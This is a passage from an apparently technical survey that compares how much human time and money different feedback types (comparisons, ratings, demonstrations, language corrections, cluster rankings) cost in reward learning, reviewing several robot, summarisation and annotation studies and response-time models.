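Using real participants doesn't by itself make the unit more realistic. In the driving study, each person answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 "rich queries". A rich query asks which of two driving clips the person prefers, then which feature, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible. The two sets had equal query counts, even though each rich query asked two questions. Basu and colleagues learned a reward from each set and showed participants the resulting driving in ten new situations. Participants chose the version learned from rich queries 74% of the time.

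This is good evidence that asking for a reason helps, though the effective sample is smaller than the roughly 100 choices. Each participant judged the same two learned rewards ten times, so a reward that turned out well by chance could have been chosen several times.

The two budgets contain the same number of queries but require different amounts of work. Twenty rich queries contain up to 40 questions, although participants could skip questions they were unsure about. Basu and colleagues report no response times, so we don't know how many ordinary comparisons participants could complete in the time 20 rich queries take. The number may be well below 40, because the second question doesn't require watching new clips. If watching the clips takes ten seconds, choosing takes three and giving a reason takes five, a rich query takes 18 seconds and an ordinary one takes 13. Participants could then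 complete about 28 comparisons in the time 20 rich queries take. With these times, a time-matched study would need to test whether eight extra comparisons are as useful as 20 reasons.

The second question may also have improved the answers to the first. In a pilot study, the estimated reliability of people's comparisons was 5.65 with rich queries and 1.6 without them. Participants thought naming features helped them compare. However, the algorithm also chose different clips for rich queries, usually pairs that differed in only a few features, which may have been easier to judge.

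Christiano and colleagues checked oracles more directly by comparing human and simulated labels for the same feedback type. On simulated robot tasks with 700 human comparisons each, human labels were between about half as efficient as the oracle's and equally efficient, except on one task where people did better, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that stood upright. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. At that speed, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes.

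An oracle's query count may therefore need to be doubled to describe real people, even for short and simple comparisons. Applying the same correction to every feedback type would preserve their ranking, but different corrections could reverse it. Suppose learning a reward takes 10 demonstrations or 40 comparisons from an oracle. If human comparisons are half as efficient as the oracle's and human demonstrations are a tenth as efficient, people would need to give 100 demonstrations or 80 comparisons. Comparisons would then require fewer queries than demonstrations, even before accounting for the time each query takes.

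### When a query count is enough

Query counts have an advantage over seconds because they help separate an answer's value to the learner from the interface's speed in collecting it. For example, replacing a slow menu with two large buttons can halve the response time without changing the learning algorithm. If a paper reports the query count, a reader can multiply it by the new time per query to update the total time, which is much harder to do when the paper reports only total seconds.

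A query count still depends partly on the interface, because an interface can affect people's answers as well as their speed. The slippery controls in the study by Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations less reliable, which would increase the number needed. A count from one interface applies to another only if people make similar errors on both.

When two algorithms use the same feedback type, the break-even cost ratio shows how safely the query count can be used to compare them. Suppose both ask people to compare pairs of five-second clips, and the first needs 60 queries where the second needs 100. The ratio is 100 / 60, or about 1.67, so the first algorithm's questions would have to take about 67% longer on average to erase its advantage. Since the clips are the same length, that is unlikely if the questions are similarly difficult.

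## What happens when feedback types are given equal human time?

Giving people equal time with each feedback type requires participants, a working interface and a learner that can keep up with their feedback, so researchers also use two less demanding designs.

### Three ways to match time

- **Equal sessions:** each participant spends the same number of minutes on each feedback type and gives as much feedback as they can.
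- **Times measured in use:** each participant answers a set number of queries of each type while someone records how long they take. The experimenter works out afterwards how the types compare at equal time.
- **Imputed time:** a simulated oracle gives most or all of the answers, and the researcher assigns a number of seconds to each.

When each feedback type gets the same amount of human time, participants' speed, mistakes and tiredness all affect the result. A participant who rushes gives more answers but probably worse ones, and the learned reward depends on both the number and the quality of the answers.

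Timing people as they give feedback provides real measurements, but the total time can differ between feedback types. Suppose someone needs 8 minutes for 20 ratings and 13 minutes for 20 comparisons. A fair test at 8 minutes compares a learner trained on 20 ratings with one trained on about 12 comparisons, so the experimenter has to evaluate the learner as feedback accumulates as well as at the end.

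When time is imputed, the researcher sets the time per answer and the error rate separately. Halving the assumed time per comparison allows twice as many comparisons in the same time budget, each as accurate as before. A real person told to answer twice as fast would probably make more mistakes.

### Thirty minutes of ratings, thirty minutes of comparisons

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran sessions of equal length. They recruited 20 people who didn't know the tasks and assigned each person one simulated robot: seven taught a cheetah to run, seven taught a swimmer to swim, and six taught a hopper to do a backflip.

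Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order, with a ten-minute break between the two. The clips lasted one or two seconds. Ratings had only two levels, such as good and bad. The robot learned during the session and kept training after the person stopped, up to 4 million steps. Before the sessions, participants watched examples of good and bad behaviour and could ask for a practice run. This time did not count towards either 30 minutes.

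On average, people gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute (about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons per session). A rating took about 4.3 seconds and a comparison about 6.9, so a comparison had to be about 1.6 times as useful as a rating to match it per minute of human time. A two-level rating and a comparison each provide at most one bit, so people could provide at most 14 bits a minute with two-level ratings and 8.7 with comparisons.

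People gave ratings faster than comparisons, but each comparison shows two clips, so they got through more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (14.03). The exception was the cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, so rating was also faster per clip.

The simulator's standard reward matches the goal for the cheetah and the swimmer, so White and colleagues could use it to score those robots directly. Averaged over seven people per robot, ratings did about as well as comparisons or better, and the robots improved quickly early in training. When an expert gave the feedback, ratings were more clearly ahead on both robots. But the expert was one of the authors and knew which method the paper proposed, and there was only one expert run of each feedback type per robot.

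White and colleagues also averaged the results of the three best participants for each robot, and in those averages ratings consistently beat comparisons. They justify the selection by noting that some people did very badly on the cheetah, perhaps because they misunderstood the task. In one rating run, the cheetah's final reward was below −10, while every other run ended above zero and usually above 20.

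A run like that does distort an average of seven. If the other six had all ended at 20, it would pull the average down to about 16. But leaving out that one run would fix this, and the analysis leaves out four of the seven. It also selects people by how well their robots did, which hides the risk that a feedback type sometimes fails badly. That risk matters to someone choosing a method for ordinary users, so the average over all seven is the better guide.

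The backflip has no standard reward, so White and colleagues made videos of what the hoppers had learned and judged the best ones themselves. Both feedback types produced a backflip, and the researchers thought the one learned from ratings looked more like what they had in mind.

All 20 participants filled in a questionnaire. They found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging than ratings, and felt that they had done the task better with ratings, but they were evenly split on which they liked more. One person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

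### The same two types with an oracle

In the same paper, White and colleagues also ran experiments with equal numbers of queries, answered by a simulated oracle. They used two other simulated robots, a walker with 1,000 queries and a four-legged robot with 2,000, and ran each setting ten times. To give ratings, the oracle divided true reward into equal bands, one for each rating level.

Whether ratings beat comparisons depended on the number of rating bands. For the walker, ratings worked better with more bands and beat comparisons when there were five or six. For the four-legged robot, ratings beat comparisons when there were two or three bands and got worse as the number rose. White and colleagues suspect that the even spacing of the bands is the cause, since it may not suit the rewards that this robot's clips earn.

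Comparisons take more human time than the same number of ratings. At the speeds from the user study, 1,000 ratings would take about 71 minutes and 1,000 comparisons about 115. In 71 minutes, people could make about 620 comparisons. If the budget were in minutes, a tie in the oracle experiments would become a win for ratings, and a narrow win for comparisons might disappear. This conversion is rough because the speeds come from different robots and from ratings with two levels. Choosing among six levels probably takes longer.

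The best number of levels may also differ between programs and people, because a person has to remember what separates a five from a six, while a program can easily apply eight levels. The expert taught the cheetah with every number of levels from two to eight, three times each, and got better results with three to seven than with two or eight. The 20 participants used two levels, one of the expert's two weakest settings, so the user study may understate what 30 minutes of rating can achieve.

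### A sevenfold saving in imputed time

Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, report much larger savings, mostly in experiments without people. In their method, the person sees a map of 2,000 states, each a still image of the robot at one moment. Similar states are close together, and hovering over a point shows its image. The person draws loops around groups of states that look about equally good, then types in the order of the groups.

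The learner turns this order into pairwise comparisons by counting every state in a higher-ranked group as better than every state in a lower-ranked one. Five groups of 20 states, for example, form ten pairs of groups, and each pair gives 20 × 20 = 400 comparisons, for a total of 4,000.

Zhang and colleagues tested cluster rankings against ordinary comparisons of two still images. They measured how long each method took to reach the best performance that comparisons achieved. In a task called Reacher, where an arm has to reach a fixed point, cluster rankings took 1,330 seconds and comparisons took 3,345, about 2.5 times as long. In the other task, where a cheetah has to stand upright on its head, cluster rankings took 1,800 seconds and comparisons took 12,489, about 7 times as long.

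A program answered all the comparisons in place of people, and it made no errors. Zhang and colleagues counted each answer as three seconds of human time, a figure from the low end of the times in the study by Christiano and colleagues. Participants in that study compared short video clips. Still images have no playing time, so three seconds may be too long for comparing them.

Dividing the totals by three gives 1,115 comparisons for Reacher and 4,163 for the cheetah. Cluster rankings lose their advantage if a comparison takes less than 1,330 / 1,115 = 1.19 seconds in Reacher, or less than 1,800 / 4,163 = 0.43 seconds with the cheetah. Other assumptions give these savings:

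| Assumed time per comparison | Saving in Reacher | Saving with the cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.5 times | 6.9 times |
| 2 seconds | 1.7 times | 4.6 times |
| 1.2 seconds | none | 2.8 times |
| 0.43 seconds | comparisons 2.8 times faster | none |

The Reacher result is fragile because a practised person might judge two pictures of an arm in a little over a second. The cheetah result would hold for any reasonable estimate of the time per comparison, because nobody is likely to look at two pictures, choose one and press a key in 0.43 seconds, thousands of times in a row.

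The times for the cluster rankings are also uncertain. One person timed a small number of rounds, and a program that picked and ranked clusters gave most of the answers. If other people took twice as long per round and needed two seconds per comparison, cluster rankings would take more time in Reacher, at 2,660 seconds against 2,230, but still less with the cheetah, at 3,600 against 8,326.

A real person used the cluster interface to teach the robot in Reacher and in a third task. The results were about as good as the program's in Reacher and better in the third task, though one bad simulated run explains the difference. No person taught the cheetah, the task behind the sevenfold saving, from start to finish, because it would have taken too much human time.

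The saving also depends on the target. Here the target is the peak that comparisons reach, which includes the slow last stretch of their learning curve, so the saving could be quite different at a slightly lower target.

### Typed feedback, timed on a real robot

*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports how long people took to give each type of feedback to a robot arm. The arm had to take a spoon off a wall hook without passing over a pan on the stove. In a comparison, the person watched two movements and picked one. In **comparative language feedback**, the person watched one movement and typed how it should change, for example "move faster".

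Ten people answered 20 queries of each type. Five began with comparisons and five with language. After every five queries, each person saw the movement that scored highest under the reward learned so far and rated it from 1 to 5.

Language feedback took 11.3% less time per query than comparisons, including typing. It also led to higher ratings over the 20 queries as a whole, and the difference was statistically significant. Matching the two on time instead of query count would help language slightly more, because people could have answered between 22 and 23 language queries in the time that 20 comparisons took.

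Like White and colleagues' ratings, language queries were faster per answer than comparisons but slower per movement watched. Twenty comparisons show 40 movements, while 20 language queries show 20, so language took nearly 1.8 times as long per movement (0.887 / 0.5). Whether language is faster per answer depends on how long the robot takes to move. If the movements are very short, typing would take up most of a language query and comparisons would probably be quicker. If they are long, watching a second movement takes longer than typing a sentence.

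An 11.3% difference among ten people isn't much to rely on, particularly since times varied more for language than for comparisons, with some people typing long sentences. The same ten people had first taken part in another study, in which they typed up to ten pieces of feedback to the same robot. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results. It gave everyone practice in typing feedback before they were timed, but no equivalent practice with comparisons.

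Participants' impressions of the time differed far more than the measured times. Nine of the ten called language feedback time-efficient, and only one said so of comparisons. Comparisons did better on convenience, with eight votes to six. An earlier version of the paper, *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), reports the same ten participants and the same 11.3%, so the two publications should count as one experiment.

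People's ratings of the language-trained robot fell between the fifth query and the tenth. One explanation Hirota and colleagues offer is that people are lenient at first and become stricter as they see more of the robot. After five queries, someone giving language feedback has watched five movements, while someone comparing pairs of movements has watched ten. If strictness grows with the number of movements watched, ratings taken after equal numbers of queries favour language feedback.

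### Summaries: a tie in labels, a saving in hours

Two older studies of text models timed people on larger jobs. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters to summarise passages from novels. For a demonstration, a trained labeller wrote a summary for the model to imitate. For a comparison, the labeller picked the better of two of the model's summaries. The comparisons were used to train a reward model, and the summariser then learned to score well on it.

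In this experiment, every model trained on comparisons was also trained on demonstrations, so it tests what to collect next once a model can already write a passable summary. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as many labels of each kind, the mixture was significantly better than demonstrations alone.

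Wu and colleagues estimate that reading a passage took 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took 4 and making a comparison took 1.5. One demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes and one comparison took 4. But labellers usually compared three summaries of the same passage in all three pairings, which spread the reading over three answers. That brought a comparison down to 1.8 minutes in practice. Multiplying these times by the number of labels gives the following totals:

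| Labels | Estimated hours | Quality of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 | about equal to the next row |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 692 | about equal to the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 | worse than the next row |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 | better than the row above |

The first two rows tie when cost is counted in labels, but combining demonstrations with comparisons takes 36% fewer hours than using demonstrations alone. The saving is larger for just the labels that differ between the two rows. After the first 5,000 demonstrations, another 5,000 take about 542 hours, while 5,000 comparisons take 150 hours and produce about the same improvement. If labellers made only one comparison per passage, the comparisons would take 333 hours. Nearly half of the time saved per comparison therefore comes from reading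 each passage once for three comparisons.

As with the word classifier, some bits were more useful than others, but the gap here was far larger. Wu and colleagues note that a comparison yields less than one bit, while a written summary may yield thousands. But most of the bits in a summary specify its exact wording, and many other wordings would have been just as good.

The experiment changed the training method along with the feedback type, since the model learned from demonstrations by imitation and from comparisons through a reward. Both could have contributed to the result. The crossover, somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 labels, also comes from a 2021 model. Wu and colleagues say that comparisons become more efficient once the model passes a certain level of quality. A stronger model might start above that level and need few or no demonstrations.

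### Translations: corrections and markings

In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) asked ten people, most of them student translators, to improve a system that translated English talks into German. Each person rewrote the faulty parts of 100 sentences and only marked the wrong words in another 100. Marking in effect rates every word as right or wrong, and the system learned to make the marked words less likely and the others more likely.

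Correcting a sentence took on average 42 seconds longer than marking one, or about five times as long, which implies roughly 52 seconds for a correction and 10 for a marking. Everyone corrected first and marked afterwards, so practice may have sped up the marking, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fivefold difference.

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one system on all 1,035 corrections, one on all 1,042 markings, and one on a fifth of the corrections, which took about as much effort as the full set of markings. They then scored the translations against reference translations by three standard measures:

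| Feedback | TER (lower is better) | BLEU (higher is better) | METEOR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| All markings | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |

At equal counts, corrections and markings tie on TER and BLEU, and corrections do better on METEOR. At equal effort, markings do better on TER and BLEU, and the two tie on METEOR. Changing the unit shifts every measure in favor of markings, but only by half a point.

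Markings seem to be more efficient only at larger time budgets. Kreutzer and colleagues also plotted translation quality against total annotation time, and found markings more efficient only from about 20,000 seconds, or 5.5 hours. That is hard to reconcile with their average times, since 1,042 markings at 10 seconds each would take only about three hours. The curves may well cross, but exactly where is doubtful. The paper's conclusion that markings took "several orders of magnitude" less effort is also doubtful, because the measured differences are fivefold in time and about twentyfold in clicks and keystrokes per character.

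Corrections took longer than markings, but when people saw the same sentence again, they agreed with their earlier corrections much more than with their earlier markings. Markings also can't show that a word is missing or that the order is wrong. When participants could choose for each sentence, they chose marking 62% of the time, yet six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting.

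### How far do these results carry over from oracles to people?

These five studies don't show how much of the difference between oracle and human results comes from time and how much from mistakes. Separating the two would require testing the same pair of feedback types on the same task with both an oracle and people, which none of the studies did. White and colleagues used different robots for their oracle and their participants, as did Hirota and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues had a person use only one of their two feedback types.

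Earlier researchers simulated markings by comparing a translation with a reference and marking every word that didn't match. Kreutzer and colleagues found this too harsh, because it marks good words whenever the reference is phrased differently. Human markers left about a quarter of the sentences unmarked.

Improvements that are clear with an oracle can also be hard to detect with people. In simulation, Hirota and colleagues' learner improved faster when it chose which movements to ask about than when it picked them at random. With ten real people, the ratings were slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. That may be partly because the human study had only 32 movements to choose from, so random selection often picked the same movements the learner would have chosen.

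A study of seven or ten people can establish only large and consistent differences. If each person is equally likely to do better with either of two feedback types, at least six of seven people will still do better with the same type 12.5% of the time. To get below the usual 5% threshold, all seven would have to do better with the same type, or at least nine of ten. Tests that use the size of each person's difference can detect more than this count, but one very bad run, like the one with the cheetah, can then change the result.

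In four of the five studies, the feedback type that took less time per answer did at least as well as the other when compared by human time, except with small budgets for marking translations. In the fifth, Zhang and colleagues' cluster rankings took longer per answer than comparisons and did better because each ranking supplied many comparisons. But every paper except Wu and colleagues' was written to propose or promote the type that did better, and only White and colleagues gave people equal sessions. Only Wu and colleagues timed demonstrations, which were written summaries. None of the five studies timed people guiding a robot arm, so they don't show whether ten minutes of demonstrations would teach the coffee arm more than ten minutes of comparisons.

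## What should the clock include, and why do some queries take longer?

An experimenter who gives people ten minutes with each feedback type still has to decide when the clock runs. With the coffee arm, the clock could keep running while the arm returns to its starting position, or pause until the person can act again. That decision can change which feedback type performs better. The choice of questions can also affect the result, because people take longer over some comparisons than others, even when the clips are the same length.

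### The parts of a query's time

The time a query takes can include:

- **watching or reading**, such as playing two clips of the arm
- **deciding** which clip is better
- **operating the interface**, from pressing a key to guiding the arm across the table
- **waiting** for the robot to reset or for the learner to pick the next query
- **breaks**
- **redoing failed attempts**, such as a demonstration that spilled the coffee

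A comparison of clips is mostly watching. A demonstration is mostly operating the arm, and the person watches and decides as they go.

A single total doesn't show how much time people spent watching and how much they spent deciding. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants watched pre-recorded videos of an assistive robot and compared pairs of settings. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, but participants finished only about 41 before a 30-minute limit. At that rate, about 44 seconds per comparison, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Shorter videos would reduce that time a lot if participants spent most of it watching, but very little if they spent most of it deciding.

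Waiting can take up most of a session. In an experiment in *ProCompNav* (2026), a robot searching for an object explores a room for between 57 seconds and almost three minutes, then asks the person three yes/no questions about the object. If each answer takes five seconds, the person spends 8% to 21% of the session answering. A sound plays when the robot is ready, so someone at home could do something else while it explores.

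Time per query also depends on how much each query shows. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares interfaces for judging text summaries and colour-enhanced images. People took longer per round with list interfaces than with simpler ones, but no longer per item. With one of the lists, they were faster per item.

### Playback and resets

Suppose again that the coffee arm can learn equally well from 10 demonstrations or 40 comparisons. A demonstration takes 24 seconds of guiding, then 30 seconds for the arm to return and someone to replace the cup. A comparison takes ten seconds to play two clips, then three seconds to choose one. These invented times give four possible totals:

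| What the clock includes besides the person's own actions | 10 demonstrations | 40 comparisons | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 240 s | 120 s | Comparisons |
| Playback | 240 s | 520 s | Demonstrations |
| Resets | 540 s | 120 s | Comparisons |
| Playback and resets | 540 s | 520 s | Comparisons, narrowly |

A reasonable rule is to count any time the person can't use for something else. Playback counts, because nobody can judge a clip without watching it. Reset time counts if the person has to stand by or replace the cup themselves. If an assistant does the reset, the assistant's time counts too.

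Failed attempts are easy to miss because the dataset may contain only the successful ones. If people spill the coffee in a quarter of their attempts, each usable demonstration takes 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 attempts on average. With resets included, ten usable demonstrations take 720 seconds instead of 540.

Playing the clips at double speed would cut the 40 comparisons from 520 seconds to 320, provided that people could still judge them properly.

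### Working time and elapsed time

**Working time** is the total time that all the people involved spend, while **elapsed time** runs from the first query to the last answer. At 13 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons take about 36 hours of working time. One person would need most of a working week, but 50 people working at once could finish in 43 minutes. The working time is the same either way, so a short elapsed time isn't evidence that a feedback type requires little human time.

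Adding people helps less when the learner uses earlier answers to choose later questions. Suppose it asks for 1,000 comparisons in 50 rounds of 20, and retrains for a minute after each round. Twenty people could answer each round in 13 seconds, then wait a minute for the next. They would finish in about an hour, which adds up to 20 hours of their time for 3.6 hours of answering. One person would need 4.4 hours, including 50 minutes of waiting. A method that retrains often can therefore save queries but still waste people's time, unless they have other work to do between rounds.

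### Why close calls take longer

People tend to take longer to compare two options that are nearly tied, so an algorithm that selects such pairs may need more human time even though it uses fewer queries.

The **drift-diffusion model**, which psychologists use to describe quick choices, explains why. It treats a decision as evidence that builds up until it reaches a bound. The running total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average speed v, but random noise keeps pushing it in both directions. The person picks the better option if the total reaches +a first, and the worse one if it reaches −a first. The bound a describes how cautious the person is. In reward learning, v is the difference in reward between the two options. The model gives two formulas:

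probability of picking the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. With a = 1, a clear question and a close one compare as follows:

| Question | v | Picks the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 98% | 0.48 units |
| Close | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 units |

The close question takes twice as long to answer as the clear one, and its answer gives far less information about which option is better. If the learner knows the size of the difference but starts with no idea which option is better, the answer to the clear question provides 0.87 bits, compared with 0.03 bits for the close one.

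The first formula is the choice rule that Jeon and colleagues use for two options, with β = 2a. In this model, people can answer more reliably by being more cautious, but they take longer. Raising a from 1 to 2 improves accuracy on the close question from 60% to 69% and makes the decision take almost four times as long.

Algorithms still have a good reason to use close questions. A learner gains nothing from a comparison whose answer it can already predict, so many algorithms choose pairs whose outcome is uncertain to them. Early on, the person may find these pairs easy, but as the learner's estimate improves, more of them are close for the person too. Close questions also help the learner measure the size of a reward difference. On easier questions, people almost always pick the better option, 98.2% of the time when v = 2 and 99.8% when v = 3, so it takes many choices to tell these two values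 apart.

Whether close questions lose time depends on how much of each query people spend deciding. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) splits response time into decision time and **non-decision time**, the time spent taking in the options and physically recording the answer. Only decision time follows the formula above.

Suppose one unit of time is four seconds, and an algorithm needs either 60 close questions or 100 clear ones. With still pictures and half a second of non-decision time, a close question takes about 4.4 seconds and a clear one about 2.4. The 60 close questions take 267 seconds and the 100 clear ones take 243, so asking close questions uses 40% fewer queries but takes 24 seconds longer. If people watch two five-second clips instead, each question takes ten seconds longer. The close questions then take 867 seconds and the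 clear ones 1,243, so asking close questions saves 30% of the time.

White and colleagues' participants were probably slow to compare the cheetah's clips because the clips looked so similar. Some algorithms are designed to avoid such delays by choosing questions that people find easy.

### Response time as evidence

If close calls take longer, a slow answer is a sign that the options are close. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use this to learn more from each comparison. They count a choice of the first option as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, and use a relationship that follows from the two formulas:

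average choice / average decision time = v / a

For the clear question above, this gives 0.96 / 0.48 = 2, and for the close one it gives 0.20 / 0.99 = 0.2. Response times help most when preferences are strong. Going from v = 2 to v = 3 barely changes how often people pick the better option but cuts their decision time by 31%.

Li and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a person's favourite option within a fixed time. They fitted the model to three datasets of real choices. In one, 42 people chose between food gambles, and in another, 31 people said yes or no to snacks. They used the fitted models to simulate each person's answers to new questions. The algorithm made fewer mistakes when it used both choices and response times than with choices alone. An algorithm that used only choices and looked for questions whose options were nearly tied did worse than both.

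In an earlier test with 50 simulated queries and no time limit, the near-tie algorithm had beaten the other choice-only algorithm when preferences were moderately strong. But in that test it had access to the true preferences, so it could identify near-ties perfectly. With a time limit, it had to guess which pairs were close, and each answer about a close pair used up more of the time budget. Li and colleagues give both reasons for the reversal, but the experiments don't separate them.

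Bad guesses may have mattered more than slow answers. By Li and colleagues' measure, one close question in the example above reveals as much about the weights as roughly 14 clear ones, so it still reveals more per second when it takes twice as long to answer.

The fitted bound a also varied between people, from 0.7 to 2.5 in the food-gamble data. The mean decision time for an exact tie is a², so it ranges from about half a second to six seconds. A slow answer from one person may therefore mean the same as a quick answer from another.

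The simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model that the method assumes, so the test was easier than one with real people. Later work has mostly extended the theory. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applies the same ratio of average choice to average time to a wider range of decision models. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a model can't always adapt to a new person's preferences from a few of their choices, and that adding response times solves this problem. In *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis adapt the method to neural networks and to questions that the learner didn't choose. Their experiments use synthetic and partly synthetic data. They warn that with language, non-decision time may depend on the text, so a slow answer might only mean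 there was a lot to read.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to estimate how strong a preference is, assuming only that the same annotator answers faster when their preference is stronger. With simulated times, the method matched a standard reward model using 61% to 83% of the data. In a dataset where 227 crowd workers had compared answers from language models, real response times were not a useful sign of preference strength. Agreement between annotators was, and it allowed the method to match the standard model on one benchmark with about 30% fewer comparisons.

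A likely reason is that the clock included too much. The workers also had to say how strong each preference was, judge the answers in several categories and justify their choices. These extra tasks lengthened the recorded times and hid any difference in how long the choice itself took. The recorded times would still be right for calculating the dataset's cost, because the workers did spend that time on it.

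### Timed annotation of text

Slow queries were already a known problem in active learning for text, where the learner chooses which sentences people should label. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, simulated annotators who corrected a program's guesses about each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The best way to choose sentences depended on the unit of pay. With a fixed price per sentence, picking the sentences with the least certain guesses worked best, and picking the longest sentences also did well. With a price per word, picking the longest was worse than picking at random. With a price per correction, random selection was narrowly the best, because the other methods tended to pick sentences that needed many corrections.

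To measure cost in hours, Haertel and colleagues used a formula from an earlier study with real annotators, where l is the number of words (counting punctuation marks) and c is the number of corrections:

seconds = 3.795 × l + 5.387 × c + 12.57

A 25-word sentence with two errors should therefore take about 118 seconds. By this formula, the best method needed 77% fewer hours than random selection to reach 96.5% accuracy. But the formula explained only about 18% of the variation in people's times. The total can still be accurate if overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but they won't if the learner keeps picking sentences that are harder than their length and number of errors suggest.

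In *Annotation Time Stamps*, Tomanek and Hahn (2010) timed every sentence, so they didn't need a formula. Two linguistics students marked the names of people, places and organisations in 3,113 sentences from news articles about plane crashes. They used keyboard shortcuts and worked through each block without a break, so the times mostly cover reading and deciding.

Active learning still saved annotation time, but by a smaller percentage than it saved words. To reach the same accuracy, the learner needed 32,513 words when it chose the sentences and 60,015 when they were random, a saving of 46%. Annotation time fell by 33%, from about 13,000 seconds to 8,728. The sentences that the learner chose must therefore have taken about 24% longer per word to annotate. This is consistent with older work that Tomanek and Hahn cite, in which annotators found such sentences harder than random ones.

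The learner can also consider time when choosing what to ask. Tomanek and Hahn (2010), in *A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning*, tested this with the recorded times. At a slightly lower target accuracy, annotation took 3,410 seconds when sentences were chosen by usefulness and time, 44% less than with random selection. When the annotator labelled only the words the learner was unsure about, the saving rose to 54%.

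These results are optimistic because the learner knew how long each sentence would take before anyone labelled it. In practice it would have to predict the time, and the formula Haertel and colleagues used shows how rough such predictions can be. Its advantage over a learner that ignored time also lasted only through the early rounds. Tomanek and Hahn think this happened because the collection was too small and the learner ran out of sentences that were both useful and quick to label.

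One of Tomanek and Hahn's methods divided a sentence's usefulness by the time needed to annotate it, and it worked only with a suitable measure of usefulness. When they used the learner's raw uncertainty score, the method did worse than random selection, because a score twice as high didn't mean twice the benefit. Settles, Craven and Friedland had also divided usefulness by time in *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (2008), and often got worse results than when they ignored time. Tomanek and Hahn suspect that the same scaling problem caused this.

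### Averages, outliers and practice

Annotation times are usually skewed, with many quick answers and a few very slow ones. In Tomanek and Hahn's study, a student averaged 1.37 seconds per phrase on one block of 500 short phrases, but times ranged from 0.54 to 10.2 seconds.

When query times are skewed, the mean and the median can give very different time budgets. Suppose nine comparisons take 4 seconds each and a tenth takes 64. The median is 4 seconds and the mean is 10, so 1,000 comparisons would take 1.1 hours by the median and 2.8 hours by the mean. The mean is the right one for a budget, because the total time is the mean multiplied by the number of queries. The median describes a typical query but doesn't reflect how long the slow ones take.

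This assumes that the 64 seconds were spent on the task. The experimenter should remove time the person spent on the phone, but keep time they spent struggling to choose between close options. For the snack data, Li and colleagues dropped answers that took less than 0.2 seconds or were more than five standard deviations above the mean. A rule like this suits a study of how people decide, but in a time budget it may leave out time people spent on the task. The two students worked without interruptions, so their slowest phrases probably took longer because they were difficult.

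People also get faster with practice. One of the students sped up over the first nine blocks (4,500 phrases) and then worked at about the same speed as the other, who showed no such trend. In Hirota and colleagues' robot study, people answered only 20 queries of each type, and sessions that short may mostly measure how fast beginners are.

Practice can reverse a ranking if it speeds up one feedback type more than another. Suppose a beginner takes 60 seconds for a demonstration and 12 for a comparison, and a practised person takes 30 and 11. The ratio of the two times falls from 5 to 2.7. If the break-even ratio is 4, comparisons are faster for the beginner and demonstrations are faster for the practised person. A clock that starts after training would leave out the time spent practising.

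## What do money and annotator training add to a count of seconds?

A laboratory pays annotators for the time they spend in training as well as the time they spend giving feedback, and it pays some of them far more per hour than others.

### The cost equation

The cost of a set of feedback is roughly:

total cost = F + N × (v × w × t + q + m)

- **F** is the fixed cost, such as writing instructions, building an interface and training annotators.
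- **N** is the number of items. An item is one piece of feedback, such as a comparison of two particular clips, however many people judge it. N includes items that the laboratory pays for and later throws away.
- **v** is the number of votes per item, meaning how many people judge it separately.
- **w** is the wage, including any fee to the platform that supplies the workers.
- **t** is the time per vote.
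- **q** is the cost of checking an item.
- **m** is the machine cost per item, such as computing or the use of a robot.

If everyone earns the same wage and people's time is the only cost, dollars are seconds multiplied by a constant, so feedback types rank in the same order in either unit. The order can change when the types need people who earn different wages, or when one type needs more equipment or computing.

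Suppose one demonstration teaches the coffee arm as much as four comparisons. An expert gives the demonstration in 120 seconds and earns $60 an hour. Three people judge every comparison, and each takes 30 seconds and earns $15 an hour.

| Unit | One demonstration | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1 | 12 |
| Seconds | 120 | 360 |
| Dollars | 2.00 | 1.50 |

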